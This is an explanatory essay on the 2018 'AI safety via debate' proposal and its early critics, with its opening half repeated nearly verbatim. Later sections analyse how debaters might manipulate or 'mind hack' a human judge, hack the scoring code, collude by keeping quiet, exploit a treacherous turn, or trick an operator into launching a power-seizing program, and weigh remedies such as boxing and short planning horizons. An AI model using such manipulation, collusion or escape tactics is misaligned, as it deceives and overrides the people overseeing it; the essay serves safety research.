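# Early objections to the 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate

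## The 2018 proposal and its first critics

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who then worked on safety at the AI laboratory OpenAI, proposed the idea in May 2018. Critics responded within days, and the three had already written down many doubts of their own.

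### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can do to supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block, and the system learns by copying. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and the system can learn from those judgments. For a third kind of task, people can't judge the answer reliably either, because it looks fine but contains a flaw they would never spot. OpenAI's post announcing the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of a system that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

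An obvious remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong, and so may the replies to them, so each would need checking in turn. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said this regress had long looked to him like a ridiculous pile of extra modules, each explaining the one below. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how strong a system could become by searching through the moves of a two-player game. If each module has to find the flaw in what came before, the pile is also a two-player game, which is a kind of problem machine learning handles well.

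### The rules of the game

The basic version has two debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, and five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

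The judge's instructions can be as simple as awarding the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. Because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the opening statement as the answer. The format also works for long answers. Irving said in the interview that if each debater has written a whole book and one of the books is bad, the other debater need only point to the malicious passage in it.

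The proposal's worked example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would then side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this and now favors Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge would have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third, so the debate does not stop when the judge first feels sure.

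Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches, the price of the flight, or how warm Alaska gets in summer. All the relevant points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. One path can be enough because the debaters choose it. Alice raised the passport because she judged it her best objection. If it fails against Bob, her weaker objections would presumably have failed too, so the judge learns something about the branches nobody explored. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game and counting the score at the end.

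This works only if a debater cannot switch branches. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would have lost immediately, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. The forum writer Gordon Worley complained about this rule early on. Debaters must also be strong enough to know which objection is their best. In the LessWrong thread *AI Safety via Debate*, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that the example doesn't meet this requirement, because a strong Alice would have foreseen the expedited service and never mentioned the passport. Irving agreed that the example was overly simple.

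### The central claim

The proposal depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. The intuition is that a liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent has to find only one inconsistency. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who falsely claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The debater will eventually be asked to name the algorithm. None exists, so the debater has to invent one, and the argument narrows to its details, perhaps down to a line of algebra that the judge can verify.

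If the claim holds, three hopes follow from it. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that training can get near such an equilibrium through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself. Self-play had by then produced very strong players of Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, and it gives each debater an opponent of roughly its own strength that improves as it does. The third is that debaters trained this way end up about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, since few developers would use the method otherwise.

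Both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as one side in a courtroom often must. The game is also strictly zero-sum, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, and two debaters who shared a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. Wei Dai pointed out that if honesty is the best strategy, strong debaters will usually open with the same answer, and it is unclear what they would then debate. Irving replied that once both have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He worried instead about nearby outcomes, in which debaters might be drawn to agree on an answer that is slightly wrong.

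Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, offers an argument that a weak judge might be enough. The argument replaces the human judge with any algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. H alone can decide only the easy problems, called P. If one debater may give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second debater may answer with y, Alice wins when there is an x such that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and this reaches one level higher. If the number of statements grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting all the primes below an enormous number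 is one such problem. So the judge's weakness need not limit what the debaters can learn, at least in theory. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. H never misreads a statement and has no prejudices, and the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power.

### Digits, cats and dogs

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the paper's only measured result comes from an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones. The judge then picked the debater whose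 digit it found more likely as the winner.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In the stricter one, the liar had to announce a false digit at the start and stick to it, but only its best result among the nine possible lies counted. In the looser one, the liar won if the judge ended up believing any wrong digit. The debate columns below give the share of test images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first.

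| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie free to change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

OpenAI's announcement and the paper's abstract report the last column, which shows a large improvement. The middle column is a closer comparison with the baseline, because in both any wrong digit counts as a failure. There the gain shrinks to 15 percentage points with six pixels. With four pixels, an honest debater who moved first won 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the result with random pixels. At four pixels, then, most of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit, which fits the reasoning about single lines of argument. The successful lies clustered on particular digits, since a 5 passes easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because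 the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing a black spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment supports the proposal's central claim in one simple setting but leaves much of the proposal untested. The experimenters decided in advance which debater would be honest, so the experiment did not show a system learning to be honest. That conclusion rests on the inference that a debater free to choose would pick the winning side. Both debaters chose moves by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. This search stood in for perfectly trained debaters, so self-play training was not tested either. The judge was a classifier with no opinions about digits that a debater could appeal to, and all the evidence it received was true.

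OpenAI put up a website where people could play a debate game about cats and dogs. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. Sides are assigned at random because players who chose their own might both be honest out of habit. The players can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also show the judge one pixel of the photograph per game.

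Revealing one pixel can be enough to settle the debate. If Alice says that a spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing that the image shows a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the two keep narrowing the disagreement until it comes down to a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

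Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they published no counts. OpenAI adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. That makes the result weaker evidence about machines, for which inventing details may be easy. "AI safety via debate" acknowledges that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

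### The critics of 2018 and 2019

The paper itself contains the first list of objections, in a section headed "Reasons to worry" with ten entries. Several concern the judge, who may believe whatever is pleasant to hear or lose track of the argument. Others concern training. For example, debaters might learn honesty, forget how to expose lies because none are being told, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Another entry is a commercial worry that a system that uses part of its capacity to argue will lag behind one that uses all of it to answer. OpenAI's announcement, dated 3 May 2018, adds that debate does not address inputs built to fool a system or situations unlike those in training, which other methods would have to handle.

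On the same day, the journalist Will Knight collected outside reactions in MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* Vincent Conitzer of Duke University thought the work early but promising. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University called the idea interesting but suggested that it might contradict itself, because the AI systems may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, which puts "the cart before the horse". If he meant that as a verdict, it seems to me too quick. During training, a debater can learn what people care about by losing arguments, and it can know what people value without giving answers that serve them.

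## The 2018 proposal and its first critics

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who then worked on safety at the AI laboratory OpenAI, proposed the method in May 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Critics responded within days, and the three had already written down many doubts of their own.

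### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can do to supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block, and the system learns by copying. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and the system can learn from those judgments. For other tasks, human judgment also fails, because an answer can look fine but contain a flaw the person would never spot. OpenAI's post announcing the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of a system that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

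An obvious remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws. But an alleged flaw may be bogus, so somebody has to point that out, and that reply may be bogus too. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said this regress had long looked to him like a ridiculous pile of extra modules, each explaining the one below. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how strong a system could become by searching through the moves of a two-player game. If each module's job is to find the flaw in what came before, the pile is also a two-player game, and machine learning is good at such games.

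### The rules of the game

The basic version has two debaters, Alice and Bob in the paper's examples, and five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

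The judge's instructions can be as simple as awarding the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the opening statement as the answer. Debaters can also give long answers. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview that if each debater has written a whole book and one of the books is bad, the other debater need only point to the malicious passage in the middle of it.

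The worked example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of this and now favors Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate continues even after the judge first feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

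The debate leaves out many points, such as the beaches, the price of the flight, and how warm Alaska gets in summer. All the relevant points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. One path can be enough because the debaters choose it. Alice raised the passport because she judged it her best objection. If that objection fails against Bob, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too, so the judge learns something about the branches nobody explored. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching a single game and counting the score at the end.

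This only works if a debater cannot switch branches. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost immediately, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. In *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, Gordon Worley (2018) considered this rule a critical defect. The single path also requires debaters strong enough to know which objection is their best. In the LessWrong forum thread *AI Safety via Debate*, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that the vacation example does not meet this requirement, because a strong Alice would have foreseen the expedited service and never mentioned the passport. Irving replied that the example was indeed too simple.

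### The central claim

The proposal rests on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. The intuition is that a liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent has to find only one inconsistency. In an example Irving gave the Future of Life Institute, a debater claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The debater will eventually be asked to name the algorithm. Nobody has such an algorithm, so the debater has to invent one, and the argument narrows to its details, perhaps down to a line of algebra that the judge can verify.

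If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Training might approach this state through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself. Self-play had by then produced very strong players of Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, and it gives each debater an opponent of roughly equal strength that improves as it does. Debaters trained this way might also be about as capable as systems with no safety training, which matters because developers could otherwise be tempted to use the unsafe systems.

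Both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, unlike in a courtroom, where one side often must. The game is strictly zero-sum because nobody can define honesty well enough in advance to reward it directly, and two debaters who shared a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. Wei Dai pointed out that if honesty is the best strategy, strong debaters will usually open with the same answer, and it is unclear what they would then debate. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both have given the same true answer. He considered it an open question what happens near that outcome, where debaters might drift into agreeing on a slightly wrong answer.

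Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, suggests that a weak judge might be enough. The argument replaces the human judge with any algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can decide only the problems in the class P. If one debater can give H evidence x to check, H can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second debater can answer with y, the first debater, Alice, wins when there is an x such that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. This extends H's reach to the level above NP. If the number of statements grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it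 takes. Counting all the primes below an enormous number is one such problem. So a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, at least in theory. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy only. H never misreads a statement and has no prejudices, and the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power.

### Digits, cats and dogs

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the paper's only measured result comes from an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could not fake a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could choose misleading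 ones. The debater whose digit the judge rated more likely won.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In the stricter one, the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, but was scored on whichever of the nine possible lies worked best. In the looser one, the liar won if the judge ended up believing any wrong digit. The debate columns below give the share of test images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first.

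| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie free to change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the main results, and the improvement is large. The middle column is a closer comparison because, as in the baseline, any wrong digit counts as a failure. There, the gain with six pixels shrinks to 15 percentage points. With four pixels, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time when moving first, hardly better than random pixels. Most of the benefit at four pixels therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit, which fits the reasoning about single lines of argument. The successful lies clustered on particular digits, since a 5 passes easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the rules, which allowed debaters to reveal only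 non-black pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment supports the central claim in one small setting and leaves much of the proposal untested. The experimenters decided in advance which debater would be honest, so the results do not show that a system would learn honesty on its own. They only support the inference that a debater free to choose would pick the side that wins. The experiment also used no self-play training. As a stand-in for perfectly trained debaters, both sides searched through 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The judge was a classifier with no opinions about digits that a debater could flatter, and all the evidence it received was true.

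OpenAI put up a website where people could play a debate game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. The sides are assigned at random because both players might otherwise be honest out of habit. The players can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal one real pixel to the judge during the game.

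Revealing a single pixel can settle the debate. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he reveals no pixel, he has in effect conceded that she is right. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing that the image shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the two keep narrowing the disagreement until it comes down to a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

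Irving and colleagues played the cat-or-dog debate game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they published no counts of the results. According to OpenAI, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard mental work. That makes the result weaker evidence about machines, which may be able to invent details with little effort. The researchers also granted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

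### The critics of 2018 and 2019

The first list of objections appeared in the paper itself, in a section headed "Reasons to worry" with ten entries. Several concern the judge, who may believe whatever is pleasant to hear or fail to follow the argument. Others concern training. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Another worry is that a system that spends part of its capacity on arguing will lag behind one that spends it all on answering. In its announcement of 3 May 2018, OpenAI added that debate does not address inputs designed to fool a system or situations unlike those in training, and that other methods would have to handle both.

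On the same day, Will Knight published outside reactions in MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* Vincent Conitzer of Duke University thought the work was early but promising. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University found the idea interesting but suggested that it might be self-contradictory, because AI systems may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, which puts "the cart before the horse". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a debater can learn what people care about by losing arguments during training, and knowing what people value is different from giving answers that serve them. In 2019 Irving conceded a related circularity. If a model of the judge must reach human level before anyone can train debaters against it, somebody has to align the judge first. He hoped that judging would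 prove easier than debating, and called the matter unresolved.

Knight's third expert, Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab, warned of circular arguments and noted that nobody had yet automated argument in natural language. Language models have since removed the second obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (4 May 2018) presented the game as teaching machines to argue and lie to get what they want. This reverses the game's purpose, which is meant to be making lying a losing strategy, but the last entry in "Reasons to worry" is a more careful form of the same suspicion.

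The LessWrong thread was open by 5 May. Wei Dai liked the paper but went through its weak points one by one. Irving had no account on the site, so Wei Dai posted his answers for him, and Christiano joined in. One question was why people don't already use such debates, for example by having two suppliers debate each other before a company chooses between them. Irving thought that human debates suffer from bad rules, because lawyers write the rules for legal debates and tenured professors write them for academic ones. Christiano expected that better debates among people were possible but would take a lot of work for modest gains. He noted that with AI the same model plays both sides, which might keep the smoother talker from winning, but he did not consider this a large advantage, because in practice a model will argue one side better than the other.

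Two longer responses had been posted by 10 May, and Rohin Shah (2018) listed both four days later in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. The LessWrong user Vaniver had played the cat-or-dog game several times and came away more optimistic, but worried that the method succeeds on toy examples because they are toys. Worley, in the other response, went through the paper section by section and became less certain that debate would work. Worley saw no strong reason to think a judge could reliably punish lying, and preferred having a single system argue both sides of a question and then look for a synthesis.

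On 19 February 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in the online journal *Distill*. They argued that the quality of human judges was an open empirical question that researchers could study immediately, with people playing the debaters. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute on 6 March, Irving named human bias as the most important reason for concern. In the second half of that year, OpenAI ran experiments on how non-experts can get correct answers out of experts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe these experiments in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*.

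Seven objections appear in the paper and this early commentary. A debater might win by attacking the judge with a message that bypasses the judge's reasoning. Training that rewards debaters for convincing the judge may produce skilled persuaders, whether or not they are honest. A word's meaning can change between statements without the judge noticing. Judges may be unable to follow a true argument, or may follow it and refuse to believe it. Sometimes the debaters themselves don't know the answer. One debater may make a false claim that the other cannot expose. Some true answers may have no short argument behind them, in which case a debate of practical length will favour answers that are easier to defend.

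## Debaters that attack the judge instead of arguing

The judge is told to look for useful true statements, but training rewards a debater for winning the verdict by any means. A strong enough debater might therefore find it easier to attack the judge than to out-argue its opponent. It could use a mind hack, a message that gets a person to do or believe something by bypassing their judgement. It could also act outside the debate, for instance by breaking into the software that records the result. Ordinary persuasive skill is a separate worry, because a judge who is persuaded that way is still weighing reasons.

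### The defence in section 5.8

Irving and colleagues accept that a strong AI system with bad aims might talk a person into dangerous acts through text alone, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about this possibility in 2002. Their defence, in Section 5.8 of the paper, rests on four premises.

1. One short sentence is unlikely to be enough for a mind hack. If the rules keep statements short, an attacker needs many of them.
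2. The opponent will notice the attack while it is still going on.
3. The opponent can expose the attack in time, and wins the debate by doing so.
4. If early attacks succeed anyway, developers may see it in the pattern of wins, for example because a debater that is learning to hack starts winning whenever it plays first.

Irving and colleagues say only that if one debater, Alice, tries to attack the judge, the other, Bob, can win by pointing this out. This assumes that Bob notices the attempt and that the judge can still listen to him.

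They also admit an exception, since a system might behave well until misbehaving will work, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. If the first successful hack persuades somebody to release the system, there will be no later wins for the developers to notice.

The other difficulty is what Irving and colleagues call an "uneasy dichotomy". People are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if debate catches attacks well enough that a debater that suddenly turns on the judge loses and unlearns the habit. But a long run of honest debates is no evidence that debate can catch an attack, because no debater has tried one. If only the debaters' honesty was protecting the judge, a large enough disturbance in training could suddenly remove that protection.

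Irving and colleagues extend the defence to attacks on the debate's own code. A misaligned Alice might hack the system from inside so that the game stops being zero-sum and both debaters win forever. They again answer that Bob could win by pointing out what she is doing. This answer is weaker for code hacks than for hacks of the judge's mind. Bob loses if Alice hacks the judge, so he has a strong reason to expose her. But if she offers both of them a permanent win, he gains more by keeping quiet than by winning one debate, provided he cares at all about later debates.

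### Wei Dai's questions

Wei Dai questioned nearly every step of this defence in the May 2018 forum discussion, beginning with the limit on statement length. In the complexity-theory argument for debate, the length of a statement may grow with the length of the question and answer. If security requires a fixed maximum length, the number of statements has to grow instead. Wei Dai gave the examples of requests to write a novel, write a program, or help a user based on everything known about that user. Debates about answers to such requests could take an impractical number of rounds. Irving agreed. Keeping the statements both short and few would avoid the problem, but would favour answers that happen to have short defences.

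Limiting each sentence also does little to limit the total amount a debater can say. Irving and colleagues consider debates of 100 statements, which would give each side fifty sentences. In a 2019 forum discussion of another safety design, one commenter put the chance above 90% that something like hypnosis would be the best strategy for a single AI system rewarded by a person's approval, if the conversations and answers were long enough. The commenter mainly meant slow influence, such as talking the person into a world view on which the system deserves generous treatment, or giving answers that feel so insightful that the person keeps asking for more. An attack like that would not need any single sentence that looks malicious, so it would be harder for an opponent to point out.

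Wei Dai then argued that to stop an attack, Bob has to know about the same weakness in the judge, recognise that Alice is exploiting it, and convince the judge before the attack takes effect. Wei Dai saw no way to know that Bob could do all of this for every weakness people have.

Self-play helps with part of this, because if one copy can find a weakness, the other can too. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers computed inside its network, from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". A planned mind hack should be about as easy to discover, but Bob may still be unable to stop it. His warning comes after Alice's statement, so a judge who reads from the top sees the attack first and may not believe the warning if Alice has already won them over.

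Wei Dai also doubted that successful hacks would leave a clear pattern in the results. A debater that can hack the judge when it plays first may also be able to when it plays second. A hack may work only on questions that let a debater disguise it as a legitimate argument. For example, a debater may be able to exploit a judge's vulnerability to conspiracy theories only when the question is about history or current events. Self-play makes hacks even harder to detect. The same system plays both sides and every debate has exactly one winner, so the system wins half its debates whatever it has learned. Developers could detect a hack only from finer patterns, such as lopsided results on one subject or for the side that plays first, and would have to know which patterns to look for.

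Christiano replied to these questions that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack." Wei Dai asked whether the paper was then more optimistic than Christiano was. Christiano called its wording a compromise that was not far from his own view. He endorsed its claims that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough for such an attack and that successful hacks may be detectable at first, except when the first hack frees the system. He did not list its claim that Bob can win by exposing the attempt. He concluded that short sentences help but don't fix the problem.

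The defence is therefore much weaker than it looks in section 5.8. One of the proposal's authors endorsed only one of the four premises without an exception, the one about single sentences. That premise only slows an attacker down, and whether anything stops the attacker depends on Bob.

During training, the judge would mostly be the model that predicts human verdicts. A debater cannot talk that model into unlocking a door or running a program, so hacking it is less dangerous than hacking a person. Debaters would probably also find such a hack more easily, since they argue before the model far more often. Irving and colleagues propose showing the same debate to the model and to a person and comparing the verdicts, which would expose a trick that fools only the model but not one that fools both.

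If a user takes the opening answer after training and skips the debate, there may be no opponent to check it. This matters most for long answers. In a debate about a 100-page report, the judge sees only the passages the debaters reveal, so Alice can warn about something dangerous in Bob's report while most of it stays hidden. A user who asks for the report without a debate reads all of it. Irving and colleagues note that a system could simulate debates after training to strengthen its answers, but they treat this as optional.

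### A debater with nothing to lose

A debater has the strongest incentive to attack the judge when it is losing. Irving and colleagues point to the same effect in Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight. This lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. In a debate where the judge only picks a winner, a losing debater might search for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important, or it might lie.

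The arithmetic for a mind hack is similar. Under a win-or-lose rule, a debater with a 5% chance of winning by argument does better with a hack that works 10% of the time, since being caught is no worse than losing. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of that score. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. A hack that works with probability *p* then earns 2*p* − 1 on average. A debater that would score −0.2 by arguing honestly gains from hacking only if *p* is above 0.4, so graded scores can deter a debater that is slightly behind. A debater that would score −0.9 still gains from any hack that works more than 5% of the time.

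A losing debater can also exploit the judge's fear of mind hacks. In the 2019 discussion, the same commenter imagined a debater, A, who is about to lose to B and claims that B is attempting a mind hack that will take control of the judge if the judge reads another word. If the judge asks A to explain, A can include its own attack in the explanation. If the judge asks B to respond and A was telling the truth, the judge is exposed to B's attack.

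Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whose debate design was under discussion, offered a rule for debaters that try to hack the judge's mind. If debater A suggests that the judge stop reading debater B, the judge stops, and a random draw gives A a 25% chance of victory. A debater would then raise a false alarm only if its chances of winning had fallen below 25%. A commenter pointed out that a debater caught attempting a mind hack would still win 75% of the time, which would make attacking a good strategy and could turn debates into a race to hack the judge first.

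No other percentage removes the difficulty. If the debater that raises the alarm wins with probability *c*, the accused wins with probability 1 − *c*, because the game is zero-sum. A small *c* discourages false alarms but does little to punish attackers, while a large *c* punishes attackers but rewards false alarms. A judge who has stopped reading has no further evidence about which debater is lying.

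Cohen next suggested that A should have to point out flaws in what B was saying instead of demanding silence, and that B should be penalized if A convinced the judge. This relies on a version of the proposal's central claim, that it is easier to expose an attempt to mystify a judge than to mystify one. The commenter replied that this assumes away a large class of weaknesses. Some software has a flaw called a buffer overflow, which lets an incoming message take control of the machine that receives it. If people have anything comparable, A's words cannot protect a judge who keeps listening to B. The commenter could find no argument in the paper that people lack such weaknesses and asked how anyone could check, and Cohen had little to add.

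I think the commenter had the stronger argument, though nobody knows whether the weakness exists. Cohen also suggested having a second person watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with the power to end the session. If that failed, the designers could change the set-up and try again. The commenter thought that repeated patching would make useful answers more likely, but would also increase the chance of eventually hitting a mind hack that does irreversible damage.

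### Acting outside the transcript

One commenter on Vaniver's account of the cat-or-dog game asked why a debater would attack only with words in the debate. If debater A could hack debater B and replace it with a dumber version, A would win every debate. A debater might also look for the most efficient way to brainwash the judge, with drugs or with words, or gather more computing power to outsmart its opponent. The commenter did not object to assuming these things away, but wanted to know when the assumption is justified.

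The defense of debate against this objection holds as long as the debaters can only make statements. That was true in the digit experiment, where each move was a choice of pixel, and the mathematical argument for debate assumes it. For a large AI system running on ordinary computers, whether the debaters are limited in this way is a question of computer security, which debate does not address.

In *The "AI Debate" Debate* (July 2020), Cohen's main objection was that even a debater confined to statements can act on the world through the person reading them. He argued that each debater stands to gain by tricking the operator, the person running the debate, into launching a program that seizes power over the world, replaces the operator with a substitute and declares that debater the winner.

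Cohen's argument starts with a single chatbot that prints words on a screen and reads what the operator types back. Cohen was fairly sure that a chatbot that cares only about the operator's next reply would never construct a catastrophic argument. He thought that one that cares about a long enough series of replies would very likely take over the world to control what it reads. Adding an opponent may make the operator harder to trick. But if both debaters are pushing the operator in dangerous directions, Cohen expected the operator to be almost as likely to end up trusting one of them as to trust a single chatbot.

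The remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. Cohen's "tiptoe approach" starts with a very short horizon and lengthens it slowly until the system just begins to do useful work. He saw a problem with this, since the horizon at which a debate becomes useful and the one at which it becomes dangerous may differ widely from topic to topic. A debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI might be especially risky.

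A commenter argued that even the shortest horizon might not be safe. Suppose the system gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to the programmers going on holiday before they reply. It maximises 0.999*U* + 0.001*V*, where *U* is its payoff if they reply as usual and *V* is its payoff if they leave. If some message does almost as well on *U* and also sets off a takeover in case they are away, the system will choose that message. Cohen answered that his chatbot prints one word at a time and cannot launch programs. The commenter granted that a system limited to one word out and one word in is probably safe, but called it totally useless, and Cohen agreed that it was useless. This left open whether the system could be useful at some length without being dangerous.

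Cohen preferred a different remedy, which was to put the person in a box too. The moderator sits in a sealed room with the debate, and the debate ends when the moderator leaves. A debater would gain nothing by tricking the moderator into going out to run some code, because the result would be settled before the code ran. Cohen contrasted this with the usual idea of boxing an AI system, in which the text channel to the outside is a giant hole in the box.

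The box works by removing a motive, so it depends on the debaters caring about nothing beyond the current debate. Training that scores each debate separately encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. The 2019 commenter also worried that the moderator might leave the room with a bad but extremely persuasive world view and spread it, even though the system had no goal of spreading it. The full version of Cohen's design dealt with this by having the moderator forget the session. Cohen said in 2019 that the arrangement might still be harmless without the amnesia, but that he did not know how to show it.

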